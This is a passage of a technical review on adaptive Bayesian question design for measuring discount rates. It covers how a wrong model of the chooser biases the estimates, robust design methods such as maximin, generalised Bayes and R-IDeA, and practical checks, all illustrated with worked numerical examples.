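The learned methods can also handle utility parameters. Another test in *Step-DAD* has agents compare baskets of three goods to infer how much they value each good and how readily they substitute one for another. Updating the network during the session raised the information gain from at least 14.7 to at least 20.0 bits. This test involves no delays and the discounting test has no unknown utility parameters, but a designer could combine them by drawing agents that vary in both a and k. Defining such a task in the toolkit requires little more than a prior and a rule for generating answers.

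The menu of questions has to change too, because no series of offers of the form "£R today, or £100 in D days" can distinguish agents A and B if they answer without errors. An adaptive method can choose a mixed profile only if the designer has included one in the menu.

If agents discount hyperbolically, a network could appear to separate k from a without any new types of question, by learning to ask at both short and long delays. It could recover both parameters very well in simulation, but the separation would still depend on the discount function having the exact form D(t) = 1/(1 + kt).

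## How a wrong model of the chooser distorts the estimated discount rate

The simulated agents used to test an adaptive method usually follow the method's own model, but real people may not follow any of the usual models. Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues ran an adaptive experiment to compare how well six popular discounting models describe people, and concluded that none was adequate. What does an estimated discount rate mean when the model behind it is wrong?

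### The closest wrong value

Misspecification means that no parameter setting of the assumed model describes how the agent really chooses. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains what Bayes' rule does in that case. As answers accumulate, the questioner's beliefs usually still narrow to a single parameter value. It is the value whose predictions come closest to the agent's real answers, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). If w(q) is the share of questions of type q, this value minimises

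Σ w(q) × KL(real answers to q ‖ predicted answers to q)

If the model is right, the true value makes every term zero, so the shares w(q) don't affect the value that beliefs converge to. With a wrong model, different questions favour different values, so the estimate depends on the shares, and therefore on the design as well as the agent.

Further answers can undo negative interference, which can happen even with a correct model, but more answers of the same kind won't undo misspecification. They only narrow the interval around the compromise, and Jewson notes that a Bayesian 95% interval no longer has its usual 95% coverage. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) points out that the closest value may not be meaningful either, particularly if the data contain outliers. The divergence heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something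 that happens, so a few careless clicks on easy questions can shift the estimate a long way.

### One agent, several discount rates

Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.01 per day and has utility linear in money. The questioner assumes exponential discounting, asks about a single delay, and finds the amount today that the agent considers as good as $100 after that delay.

| Delay | Amount today as good as $100 later | Exponential rate that fits, per day |
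|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $77 | 0.0087 |
| 172 days | $37 | 0.0058 |
| 1 year | $22 | 0.0042 |
| 5 years | $5 | 0.0016 |

Each rate is the average of the agent's falling discount rate over the delay in question, so it is correct for that delay but gives wrong values when applied to another. For example, the 30-day rate implies that $100 in a year is worth about $4 today to this agent, when it is actually worth $22.

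With β = 10 and 100 answers near indifference, the 95% interval runs from 0.0070 to 0.0104 for the 30-day questions and from 0.0037 to 0.0047 for the one-year questions. These intervals don't overlap, so two careful researchers who asked about different delays could publish precise but incompatible estimates for the same person. The estimate settles at 0.0047 if the questions are split evenly between the two delays, and at 0.0082 if nine in ten concern 30 days.

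### When the estimate chooses the questions

An adaptive method makes the shares w(q) depend on the estimate. Suppose the questioner above lets the computer choose the delay and the amount offered today, with the later payment fixed at $100. Once the estimate of r is fairly precise, the most informative question under the exponential model has a delay of 1/r and offers the estimated indifference amount today. At that delay, a small change in r changes the present value of the later payment the most.

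After some questions about 30 days, the estimate is 0.0087, so the method moves to a delay of 114 days. The agent's answers there fit a rate of 0.0067, which makes 150 days the best delay. This continues until the estimate settles at 0.0058 and the delay at 172 days. The method then repeats nearly the same question, and its uncertainty around 0.0058 keeps shrinking. The estimate would stay at 0.0087 if the menu stopped at 30 days, and would be 0.0042 if the menu started at a year.

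Economists have studied the same kind of loop in people who learn from the results of their own actions. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes a resting point at which an agent's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest fit to the data those actions produce. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the actions may never settle, but under certain conditions, if the frequencies of the actions settle, they do so at such a point. An adaptive questioner's actions are its questions, so 0.0058 at 172 days is a resting point of this kind. Answers to adaptive questions are not independent draws, but *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which beliefs converge even when the data depend on one another and every hypothesis is wrong.

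### Errors about discounting and utility

Some modeling errors bias the estimated discount rate in a predictable direction. An exponential model fitted to a hyperbolic agent's choices gives a lower rate when the delays are longer. A hyperbolic model fitted to an exponential agent's choices gives a higher rate when the delays are longer. For an exponential agent with a true rate of r = 0.0058 per day, the fitted k is 0.006 for questions about 30 days and 0.020 for questions about a year.

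A suitable pair of questions can reveal that a model assumes the wrong shape for the discount curve. Suppose the first question offers $80 today or $100 in 30 days, and the second offers $20 today or $100 in 300 days. The hyperbolic agent takes the $80 in the first but waits in the second. An exponential agent takes the $80 only if its rate is above 0.0074 and waits in the second only if its rate is below 0.0054, so no single rate produces both answers. A program that fits only the exponential model will therefore treat one of the answers as noise. Doyle, Chen and Savani (2011), in *New designs for research in delay discounting*, developed a general method for building such questions. Their method can make the exponential and hyperbolic rates implied by a set of questions uncorrelated, or even perfectly opposed.

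Choosing the hyperbolic model doesn't guarantee that k measures patience. The economist Enke reports evidence that hyperbolic choices come from mistakes in evaluating complicated delayed payments. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure, grew when the experimenters made the problems more complex, and appeared almost identically in similar calculations without delays. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially at 0.002 per day but, because it finds the problem hard, moves its answers a fifth of the way towards $50. It then values $100 in a week at $89, which implies a rate of 0.017 per day, more than eight times the true rate. At a delay of one year, the implied rate is almost exactly right.

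Wrongly assuming linear utility makes agent B from the earlier examples (a = 0.5, r = 0.26) look about twice as impatient as it is if the questions concern single-dated rewards. With other questions, the same assumption can make B look too patient. Agent B prefers to spread its money over time, so it would want about $158 today in exchange for $50 today and $50 in a year. An analyst who assumes linear utility would conclude that B values next year's $50 at $108 today, which implies a discount rate of −0.77. A program that rules out negative rates would report a rate of zero.

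### Errors about what the agent believes

An agent that doubts it will be paid looks more impatient than it is. If it thinks each day of waiting adds the same risk, exponential discounting still fits its choices perfectly, so a researcher can't detect the error from the fit.

Doubt that doesn't grow with the delay is easier to notice but looks like present bias. An agent with r = 0.001 per day who sees a 10% chance that the experimenter will never send any later payment seems to discount at 0.0045 per day over 30 days and 0.0013 per day over a year. These rates may predict its choices well as long as it distrusts the payer equally, but they are little help in predicting its choices with a payer it trusts.

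If the agent has never tried one of the options, an observer who assumes it knows that option's value can estimate a discount rate that is too high or too low. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can eat at a familiar restaurant worth 1, or walk two steps further to a new one that is actually worth 2. It expects the new one to be worth only 1.1, which discounts to 0.81 × 1.1 = 0.89, so it chooses the familiar one. The observer assumes the agent expected 2 and infers that γ² is below 0.5, and γ below 0.71. If the agent instead expected 2 from a new restaurant that was really worth 1.1, it would make the walk, and the observer would infer a γ above 0.95.

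### Temptation that the agent regrets

A naïve hyperbolic agent can also mislead an observer who knows exactly how much it values each option. Suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 5, and a meal at a cafe two steps beyond the donut shop is worth 8. Five steps from the donut shop, the agent prefers the cafe (1.00 to 0.83) and sets out for it. One step from the shop, it prefers the donut (2.5 to 2.0). An observer who assumes exponential discounting would infer that the discount factor γ is above 0.79 from the first part of the walk and below 0.79 from the last part. If the observer records only where the agent ends up, the estimate will describe how the agent behaves when tempted and will poorly predict the plans it makes in advance.

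Evans and colleagues tested whether people's interpretations of such an agent's behaviour matched those from their early model, described above. Participants saw paths on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two donut shops. On one path, the agent headed for the cafe but stopped for donuts on the way. On another, it took a longer route to the cafe that avoided the tempting donut shop.

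In the first experiment, 120 people had seen the agent choose the cafe twice and knew that it was familiar with the neighbourhood. They rated two explanations most plausible: that the agent gave in to temptation on the first path, and that it avoided temptation on the second. In the second experiment, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. They more often wrote that the agent liked the shop it ended up at, or that it had a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer shop was open. Temptation ranked lower, both among the participants and in the model, because it explains the path only if the values of the donut and the cafe fall within a narrow range.

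The third experiment showed 50 people the three visits described earlier, two to a donut shop and one to the cafe. 54% inferred that the agent preferred the cafe, close to the model's probability of 0.59, but the reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. All three experiments compare the model with human intuition, not with a known preference. They show that temptation is a natural explanation, and that people readily abandon it when they know less about the agent.

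Later, more formal work is less encouraging. Skalse and Abate give an example in which two policies both count as sophisticated but assign different values to the same actions. An observer who correctly assumes a sophisticated hyperbolic agent may therefore still have to choose among several predictions.

A wrong discount rate can also distort the estimated reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for a wide class of models, including the usual ones with exponential discounting, *any* error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward function. This is a worst-case result. The hardest cases are when large losses now almost cancel large gains later. For example, an action with a reward of −90 now and 101 at the next step is worth 0.9 if γ = 0.90 but −0.11 if γ = 0.89.

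### Questions that change the answers

In all the errors described so far, the questions don't change the agent's preferences. But people partly work out what they prefer while answering, and the questions can influence what they decide.

Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure discount rates?*, compared three ways of measuring discount rates. They tested 516 people online and analysed the 316 who passed an attention check. Some people named the future sum that would be as good as $300 now, some chose from a fixed list of offers, and some answered a sequence of questions that adapted to their choices. For gains, the median discount rate k per year was 0.74 when people named a sum, 1.59 with the list and 2.55 with the adaptive sequence.

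The order of the list mattered too. People who began with small future sums took the immediate money at first and tended to keep taking it, so they seemed more impatient than people who began with the largest sum, $85,000. Order also affected the answers when people were asked to name a sum themselves. People who named a sum after making choices gave higher discount rates than people who named one first.

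The range of offers probably matters too, although the evidence comes from comparing separate studies. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which offered $250 today or up to $410 later, the median k was 0.28. Those offers can't measure a k above 0.64, so they would have capped the estimates for much of the later sample whether or not they influenced anyone's preferences.

Lower estimates did not predict choices better. At the end, participants chose between $100 now and $200 in a year, with a chance of real payment. For people who had considered gains, this choice correlated at 0.67 with the discount rate from the list, 0.33 with the rate from the adaptive sequence, and only 0.07 with the rate from naming a sum. The adaptive sequence had no consistent advantage over the fixed list. Participants also found it tiring, partly because many of its questions were close to their indifference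 points and hard to answer.

The number of questions can also change what an estimate measures. In *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022) tracked the mouse movements of 300 people who had to open boxes on the screen to see the amounts and delays. On average, they opened 8.9 boxes for the first question and 4.9 for the thirty-second. They also increasingly compared amount with amount and delay with delay, instead of weighing each offer as a whole. When the screen gave delays in hours instead of days, people chose the earlier payment more often, although the offers were equivalent.

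To find out whether this harms prediction, Li and colleagues re-estimated people's time preferences after each of the 20 questions in DEEP, the adaptive method described earlier. The 1,308 people in their data had also answered 12 other questions about dated payments. The long-run discount factor from DEEP predicted those answers best after nine questions, and the present-bias factor after seven. Further questions made the predictions worse. The long-run factor's predictions of self-reported habits, such as smoking and flossing, stopped improving after about six questions. Its predictions of credit scores, for 417 people in a second sample, stopped improving after about seven. The later declines in predicting habits and credit scores were not statistically significant.

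Li and colleagues think the estimates converge on how people handle this particular task, which differs from how they decide elsewhere. They acknowledge that adaptive questions also become harder as the session goes on, which may contribute to the decline. Misspecification could produce a similar pattern without any change in the respondent if the later questions concentrate on a range of delays where the model's best fit is different. But Li and colleagues also found an early peak in a fixed series of choices between computers, so adaptive selection can't be the whole explanation.

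### When adaptive questions make the bias worse

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated adaptive and random questioning with both correct and incorrect models. They measured how well each fitted model predicted answers across the whole range of questions of interest. With a correct model, adaptive selection reached the same accuracy as random selection, but faster. With a wrong model, adaptive selection ended up less accurate than random selection, and the loss tended to be greater the further the model was from the truth.

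The clearest case is a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends of the range, but a line through the ends of a curve misses the middle. The choice of measurements here doesn't depend on earlier results, so adaptive selection can increase the error even without a feedback loop, just by choosing an unrepresentative set of questions.

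Sloman and colleagues found the same effect in simulated choices about whether to accept gambles. The simulated people distorted probabilities and disliked losses, but the questioner modelled them as maximising expected utility. None of the simulations involved delayed rewards, so they show that measurements of discounting could be biased in this way, but not how large the bias would be.

In the straight-line example, the extra error disappeared when the model assumed ten times as much noise in the answers. Sloman and colleagues then repeated the test with the measurement points that the low-noise model had chosen, and got nearly the same improvement. The benefit therefore came from less confident predictions rather than better questions. Assuming more noise also means that the questioner learns less from each answer, and it doesn't correct the discount rate. In the 30-day example, a lower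 assumed β would widen the interval around 0.0087 but not move its centre.

Unrepresentative questions do not always make predictions worse. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show that the total error also depends on whether the errors from the wrong model and from the choice of questions point in the same direction. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 weights a reward 30 days away at 0.77 and one a year away at 0.22. With an even mix of questions about the two delays, the exponential model predicts 0.87 and 0.18. If nine in ten questions concern 30 days, it predicts 0.78 and 0.05. The unbalanced questions almost cancel the model's error at 30 days but greatly increase it at a year.

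In two of Tang and colleagues' three simulated settings, the method that predicted best also used the least representative questions. But a questioner who doesn't know how the model is wrong can't assume that the errors will cancel. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that information gain can favour questions that look highly informative under the assumed model but are not.

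### Errors that do no harm

Whether a bias matters depends on what the questioner wants to know. A lender who cares only about one-year loans can ask about one-year delays and fit an exponential model. The fitted rate of 0.0042 gives the right weight to a payment one year away, even though the agent discounts hyperbolically.

A wrong value for the choice sensitivity β can also be harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that reward inference under the logit rule tolerates any error in β. If the assumed β is half the true one, all the inferred rewards are twice as large, and the agent's ranking of plans stays the same. Similarly, if the questions used to estimate a discount rate concern one delay and the amounts offered lie evenly on both sides of the indifference point, a wrong β changes the width of the interval for the discount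 rate but not its centre.

Adaptive selection can preserve the ratio between agents' discount rates, which fixed questions can distort. Suppose a second hyperbolic agent has k = 0.1, ten times that of the first. With a fixed delay of 30 days, the exponential model makes the second agent look 5.3 times as impatient as the first, and with a fixed delay of a year, only 2.4 times. An adaptive method that can choose any delay settles at 172 days for the first agent and 17 days for the second. Its estimates are 0.0058 and 0.058, which have the correct ratio. The estimate settles at 0.58 times k for any hyperbolic agent, so a researcher who only wants to compare people could use the wrong model without losing information.

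The comparison fails if people's discount functions have different shapes. An exponential agent with r = 0.0065 would get a higher estimate than the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 and so look more impatient, even though it values $100 in 30 days more highly ($82 versus $77).

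## Choosing questions when the model of the chooser may be wrong

When an adaptive method assumes exponential discounting but the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.01 per day, the method eventually selects questions about a 172-day delay over and over, and its estimate of the discount rate settles at 0.0058 per day. The fitted curve and the agent's real curve cross at that delay, where both give a reward a weight of 0.37, so no number of answers to this question could show that the exponential model is wrong.

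Researchers have developed several ways of choosing questions that allow for errors in the model of the chooser. They have applied two of these to choices between dated rewards: comparing rival models of discounting and fitting a flexible curve. Other methods involve preparing for the worst case, giving each answer less weight, or matching the questions to the decisions to be predicted. The evidence for these comes from simulations of other problems, so their value for measuring discount rates is partly inferred.

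### Asking which model is right

A questioner who isn't sure how the agent discounts can keep several models in play and score each question by how much its answer should reveal about which model is right:

I(model; answer) = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the model)

For each model, the questioner averages the answer's probability over that model's own parameters. The score is therefore ETIG with the model as the target and every parameter as a nuisance. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung used this kind of criterion in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People* to choose among power, exponential and hyperbolic models of how people forget.

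Suppose the two curves that cross at 172 days are equally likely. With β = 10, the questioner offers $100 later against an amount today that lies halfway between the two models' predictions:

| Delay | Weight if hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | Weight if exponential, r = 0.0058 | Information about the model, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.022 |
| 172 days | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 year | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.040 |
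| 550 days | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.055 |

The delay that the exponential method selects is the worst one for testing it. At 550 days, about 20 answers would be enough on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, if the questioner already knows each model's parameter. Otherwise, a single delay is never enough, because an exponential rate of 0.0042 matches the agent perfectly at one year. The questioner then needs a second delay, or the earlier test that postpones both rewards equally.

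Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues (2016), in *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting*, applied the method to six popular discounting models. They compared it with several non-adaptive designs in simulation, then ran it with people. Each model was inadequate for some participants. The researchers concluded that a general model must allow discount rates to rise as well as fall with delay. The constant-sensitivity model described earlier allows both, but it may still fit poorly.

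For a discount-rate study, the finding is a reason to compare models person by person instead of choosing one for the whole sample. It is also a reason to report the weight on a reward one year away, which every model gives. The models don't share a parameter, so an average of r and k would mean nothing. If the two models in the table were still equally likely at the end of the session, the average weight would be 0.17, and the range of uncertainty should include both 0.12 and 0.22.

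The probabilities of the candidate models always add up to 1, so a wrong model can receive nearly all of the probability if its rivals are worse. One response is to assume much less about the shape of the discount curve. Chang, Pitt and Myung, in *Data-driven modeling of delay discounting identifies novel discounting behavior*, point out that most models assume a simple monotonic relationship between delay and value, which is one reason they miss some of what people do. In *Modeling Delay Discounting using Gaussian Process with Active Learning*, Chang, Kim and colleagues fit a flexible curve to the answers and use it to select the next question. This would protect a study from a wrong discount function, but it would not separate discounting from utility if all the questions concerned single-dated rewards.

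Choosing questions is also harder when a model of choice is easy to simulate but has no formula for the probability of an answer. *Online Simulator Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* presents a method for such models that took as little as a hundredth of the computing time of competing methods. The simulated tests covered memory, signal detection and risky choice, but not delayed rewards.

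### Preparing for the worst case

A questioner who can't list the rival models can instead consider everything close to the current one. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, do this for the prior. Their ambiguity set contains every prior q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the stated prior p is at most ε. The best question is the one with the highest information gain under the least favourable prior in the set:

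max over questions of [min over q of EIG(question, q)], with KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ε

The inner problem is hard to solve exactly, so Go and Isaac replace EIG with a linear approximation that is exact at p. The approximation differs from the true worst case by at most ε, and a program can compute it from the same samples used to estimate EIG. In their numerical tests, the robust score also seemed to compensate for the extra variability from drawing too few samples.

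Two blood tests illustrate the idea. A doctor thinks a patient has a condition with probability 50%. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm in half of healthy patients. Test B errs 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. At the doctor's estimate of 50%, both tests have an information gain of 0.31 bits. If the true probability could be anywhere between 40% and 60%, A's gain could drop to 0.28 bits and B's only to 0.30, so a cautious doctor chooses B.

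The earlier choice between a concert tonight and $100 in a year has the same structure as test A, with impatience as the condition and choosing the concert as a positive result. An impatient agent always chooses the concert, and a patient one chooses it half the time. A questioner who is unsure how common impatience is should therefore prefer a question that patient and impatient agents answer equally reliably.

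Go and Isaac's method treats the rule that connects parameters to answers as certain. It also excludes any parameter values that have zero probability under the original prior. If a questioner has fixed utility as linear, every prior in the set fixes it as linear too, and agent B (a = 0.5, r = 0.26) still seems to have a discount rate of 0.51.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* extends the set to the answers. An imaginary opponent may change the joint distribution of parameters and answers, within a limited divergence from the assumed model, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The resulting score for a question is a quantity known as Sibson's mutual information, here with a trust exponent τ between 0 and 1:

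I_τ = [τ/(τ − 1)] × ln Σ [average over θ of p(answer | θ)^τ]^(1/τ)

The sum is over the possible answers. The score approaches ordinary EIG as τ approaches 1 and falls to zero for every question as τ approaches 0. When τ is close to 1, the score is roughly EIG minus (1 − τ)/2 times the variance of the information gained, so it penalises questions that are sometimes very informative and sometimes misleading. The analysis needs the same caution, and the worst case leads to a posterior proportional to the prior times the τ-th power of the likelihood.

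Worrying about the answers can reverse the choice that worrying about the prior suggests:

| Score, in bits | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information gain | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Worst case for a prior between 40% and 60% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Maximin score, τ = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Maximin score, τ = 0.5, if A also misses 2% of cases | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Test A gets a better maximin score partly because the model assigns it no chance of missing a case. The opponent can shift probability between outcomes that are possible under the model, but can't introduce one that has zero probability. If the model instead gives A a 2% miss rate, A's score drops by a third and B scores higher. In a discounting study, a model in which impatient people never wait by mistake would make some questions look safe for the same reason. The model should therefore give every answer to every question a nonzero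 probability, even if only to allow for careless clicks.

The paper tests the method on two simulated problems in which the real data are noisier than the model assumes, with 10,000 experiments each. One is an A/B test, which divides people between two groups to compare success rates. With ordinary scoring and updating (τ = 1), the typical error was 0.106 for the best allocation and 0.109 for a random one, so choosing the best allocation barely helped. With a more cautious setting, τ = 0.115, the errors were 0.071 and 0.090. In the other problem, fitting a straight line, lowering τ reduced the best design's error only from 0.257 to 0.247. Ordinary 95% intervals were much too narrow in both problems, and lowering τ improved them.

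These results don't determine which τ to use. The paper treats that choice as a judgement, made before the data arrive, about how far to trust the model. Too much caution can also produce odd designs. With 100 people to allocate and τ at 0.147 or below, the best maximin design put nobody in one of the two groups, so the estimate for that group depended entirely on the prior. The average error was still low, but a discounting study that dropped the questions that measure utility could no longer separate r from a.

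### Learning less from each answer

The cautious posterior is a special case of generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function that measures how badly a parameter value fits an answer:

posterior ∝ prior × e^(−τ × loss)

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and τ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use the same loss to choose questions. Their score is the Gibbs expected information gain:

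GEIG = Σ weight(answer) × KL(posterior after the answer ‖ prior)

The weight of an answer is proportional to the average of e^(−τ × loss) over the prior. In ordinary expected information gain (EIG), the weight is the answer's probability under the model. With a suitable loss, answers that look like errors count for less both when planning the experiment and when analysing it.

One loss function that Barlas and colleagues favour reduces the influence of answers far from the expected value. In its standard form, an answer three spreads away gets a weight of 0.32, compared with 1 for an answer exactly as expected. This would suit studies in which people name a sum, because typing $4,000 instead of $400 would have little effect on the estimate. The loss requires answers on a continuous scale, but for choices between two options the questioner could still use the negative log-likelihood with τ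 below 1.

Lowering τ, like assuming a lower β, would widen the interval for a discount rate without moving its centre. Lowering τ to 0.25 has about the same effect as discarding three-quarters of the answers. The two researchers who fitted an exponential model to the same hyperbolic agent, one at 30 days and the other at a year, got intervals that did not overlap. At a τ of about 0.24, the intervals would start to overlap. The researchers would no longer contradict each other, but neither would know that the agent's discount rate falls with delay.

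Barlas and colleagues simulated four problems, each under three conditions: a correct model, outliers in the data, and a wrong assumption about noise. None of the problems involved delay. In the one closest to measuring time preference, the agent answered ten questions about its tastes by choosing between pairs of baskets of goods. At τ = 0.6, the method had low prediction errors in all three conditions.

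The other results depend on whether and how the model was wrong. In a study of drug concentrations where half the observations could be outliers, the new method often predicted best, but when the model was correct it learned too slowly and fell behind ordinary Bayesian design. In a task of locating two hidden signal sources, it did better with outliers but had no advantage when the assumed noise was only slightly wrong. A poor choice of τ can also do harm. In the drug study, one version with τ = 0.2 predicted worse as it collected more data. Barlas and colleagues know of very few ways to choose τ before collecting data.

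They also checked whether the improvement came partly from the questions or only from the cautious analysis. With outliers, questions chosen by GEIG led to better predictions in the drug and signal problems than questions chosen by ordinary EIG and analysed in the same cautious way. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* shows that GEIG and the maximin score can lead to very different experiments. At τ = 0.147 in the A/B test, GEIG put 39 of the 100 people in the group that the maximin design left empty. The typical error was 0.076 with GEIG and 0.071 with the maximin design.

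### Matching the decisions to be predicted

None of these scores depends on what the questioner will use the estimate for. Tang and colleagues start from there. Let f* be the agent's true response to a question, f̄ the best prediction that the assumed model can make across the decisions of interest, and f̂ the prediction after fitting the model to the answers. The average squared error is then

average (f̄ − f*)² + average (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average [(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

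The first term is the error built into the model, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second is the error from fitting the model to a limited and perhaps unrepresentative set of answers. The third is negative if the two errors tend to point in opposite directions, which Tang and colleagues call de-amplification.

Suppose decisions about 30 days and one year matter equally in the earlier example of the hyperbolic agent. The true weights are 0.77 and 0.22, and the best exponential curve gives 0.87 and 0.18. When nine in ten questions concern 30 days, the fitted curve gives 0.78 and 0.05, and its squared error is

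0.0055 + 0.0114 − 0.0033 ≈ 0.014

It would be about 0.0055 with an even mix of questions. The unbalanced questions do produce de-amplification, but the gain is less than a third of what the fitting error adds.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio between a question's share of the decisions to be predicted and its share of the questions asked. An even mix has a ratio of 1. The unbalanced set has a ratio of 5, since one-year decisions make up half of the decisions to be predicted but only a tenth of the questions asked. If an adaptive method asks only about 172 days, the ratio is infinite, so there is no guarantee.

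The R-IDeA method scores questions for representativeness and de-amplification as well as information. Scoring de-amplification requires the questioner to guess how the model is wrong. In the original simulations, R-IDeA predicted better than methods that used information alone, representativeness alone, or the two together. It did less well in a comparison by Barlas and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on R-IDeA. In the drug study with a misspecified model, its errors were so large that Barlas and colleagues left it off the chart. One likely reason is that R-IDeA changes how the questioner selects data but not how the questioner learns from them, so outliers keep their full influence.

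In a discount-rate study, this approach would protect predictions about a specified set of decisions, but it would not make the fitted r a better description of the agent. A pension provider that wants to know how people value money received in twenty years should ask about long delays, even if a fitted curve makes short ones look more informative.

### Checks that don't depend on a particular method

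A questioner can add some safeguards to any of these methods at the cost of a few extra questions.

*Repeated questions* measure how noisy the agent's choices are without assuming a discount function. Suppose the fitted model implies that an agent picks its preferred option 90% of the time on some question. Two answers to that question should then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree 98% of the time, the agent picks its preferred option about 99% of the time, and the model is treating a regular feature of the agent's choices as noise. The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't remember their answers. Placing some early and some late can also reveal a change in how people approach the task. Repeats can't reveal a constant bias, such as the one caused by wrongly assuming linear utility.

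Fixing a share of the questions in advance limits how unrepresentative an adaptive session can become. If 30% of the questions follow the same distribution as the decisions to be predicted, Tang and colleagues' ratio can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however the adaptive method chooses the other 70%. Fitting the two sets separately also tests the model. For the hyperbolic agent, the fitted exponential rate is 0.0058 with adaptive questions and 0.0047 with fixed questions split between 30 days and one year. With 100 answers of each kind and β = 10, the gap would be slightly more than two standard errors. A 20-question session with one person would almost certainly be too short to detect it, so this check works best on a whole sample.

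Held-out predictions are useful only if the held-out questions differ from the ones used for fitting. More questions about a 172-day delay would confirm the discount rate of 0.0058. Suppose the questioner holds out a choice between $17 today and $100 in a year. The fitted model predicts that the agent will take the $17 in 62% of cases, but the agent does so in 39%. About 20 such answers would usually expose the error.

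### Comparing two kinds of question

The most revealing check is to estimate the discount rate twice, using types of question that rest on different assumptions. Suppose the questioner asks agent B to choose between $60 today and $100 in a year, and estimates the rate as if utility were linear. The questioner then asks B to choose between a 50% chance of $100 today and a 65% chance of $100 in a year. The estimate from the second type of question doesn't depend on the curvature of utility, but it does assume that B maximises expected utility and treats gambles and waiting alike.

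B is indifferent in both cases. With β = 10 and 100 answers to each question, the results are:

| Questions used | Estimate of r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single-dated rewards, linear utility | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Same prize, different chances | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Both together, with all the assumptions | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.48 |

The two separate estimates are about five standard errors apart, so at least one set of assumptions must be wrong. Neither interval reveals this on its own, because each model fits its own answers perfectly. Combining all the answers in a single model hides the problem. The combined interval is narrower than either separate interval and excludes both separate estimates, including the correct one. The questioner should therefore compare the separate estimates before pooling the data.

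The comparison doesn't show which estimate is right. Agent C, whose utility is linear over time (r = 0.51) but who gambles as if its exponent were 0.5, would give the same pair of estimates, and for C the first one is right. A third type of question can distinguish B from C. Offered a choice between $100 today and a split of $50 today and $50 in a year, B takes the split and C takes the $100.

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. *Avoiding the Curves* (Laury, McInnes and colleagues, 2012) compared two such methods, joint elicitation and the lottery-probability method. The direct method, which varies the weeks in which a fixed payment arrives, is a better check on either because it involves no gambles. It also assumes nothing about the shape of the discount function, as *Discounting health and money* notes, so the questioner can use it to check the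 exponential and hyperbolic models too.

Two methods can also rank people identically and still disagree about everyone's discount rate. If every participant had a = 0.5, estimates that assumed linear utility would be exactly twice the true rates and perfectly correlated with them. Researchers often report only correlations, but this check requires comparing the rates themselves. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* describes a more demanding comparison. In that study, 63 students made choices in a wordless task with short delays that they experienced, and then chose between verbal offers with short and long delays. The reliability it reports is evidence that these tasks measure something in common, but it is weaker evidence about utility unless the tasks also rely on different assumptions about utility.

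Disagreement between estimates may also reflect a real difference in behaviour. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, 14 of 20 people discounted purely exponentially in a task where doing so maximised their total reward. Hyperbolic models, however, usually describe answers to questionnaires better. If people adapt their discounting to the task, both estimates can be right, and the questioner has to decide which task resembles the decisions that matter.

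### When no selection rule can help

All these methods choose from a menu of questions. Suppose two models give the same probability to every answer to every question on the menu. After any series of questions and answers, the odds between the models are

odds before × [p₁(answer 1)/p₂(answer 1)] × [p₁(answer 2)/p₂(answer 2)] × …

Both models give every answer the same probability, so every likelihood ratio equals 1 and the odds between the models never change. Choosing questions adaptively doesn't help, because each choice depends only on earlier questions and answers, which are equally likely under both models. Raising the probabilities to a power τ leaves the ratios at 1. Representative questions don't help either, because both models fit the answers equally well.

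Choices can't distinguish agents A and B when the menu contains only single-dated rewards and the noise depends on ratios of value. Adding a mixed profile separates them. A mixed profile wouldn't separate A from C, because they agree about every certain payment, but a gamble would. The question to add therefore depends on which explanation the questioner wants to rule out.

A questioner can check for this problem before the session by searching the menu for the question on which two rival models' predictions differ most. If the largest difference is zero, or so small that separating the models would take too many answers, the menu needs a new kind of question. For example, with the exponential and hyperbolic curves that cross at 172 days, a questioner limited to delays between 150 and 200 days would need hundreds of answers to reach odds of 20 to 1, but only about 20 answers if the menu included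 a delay of 550 days.

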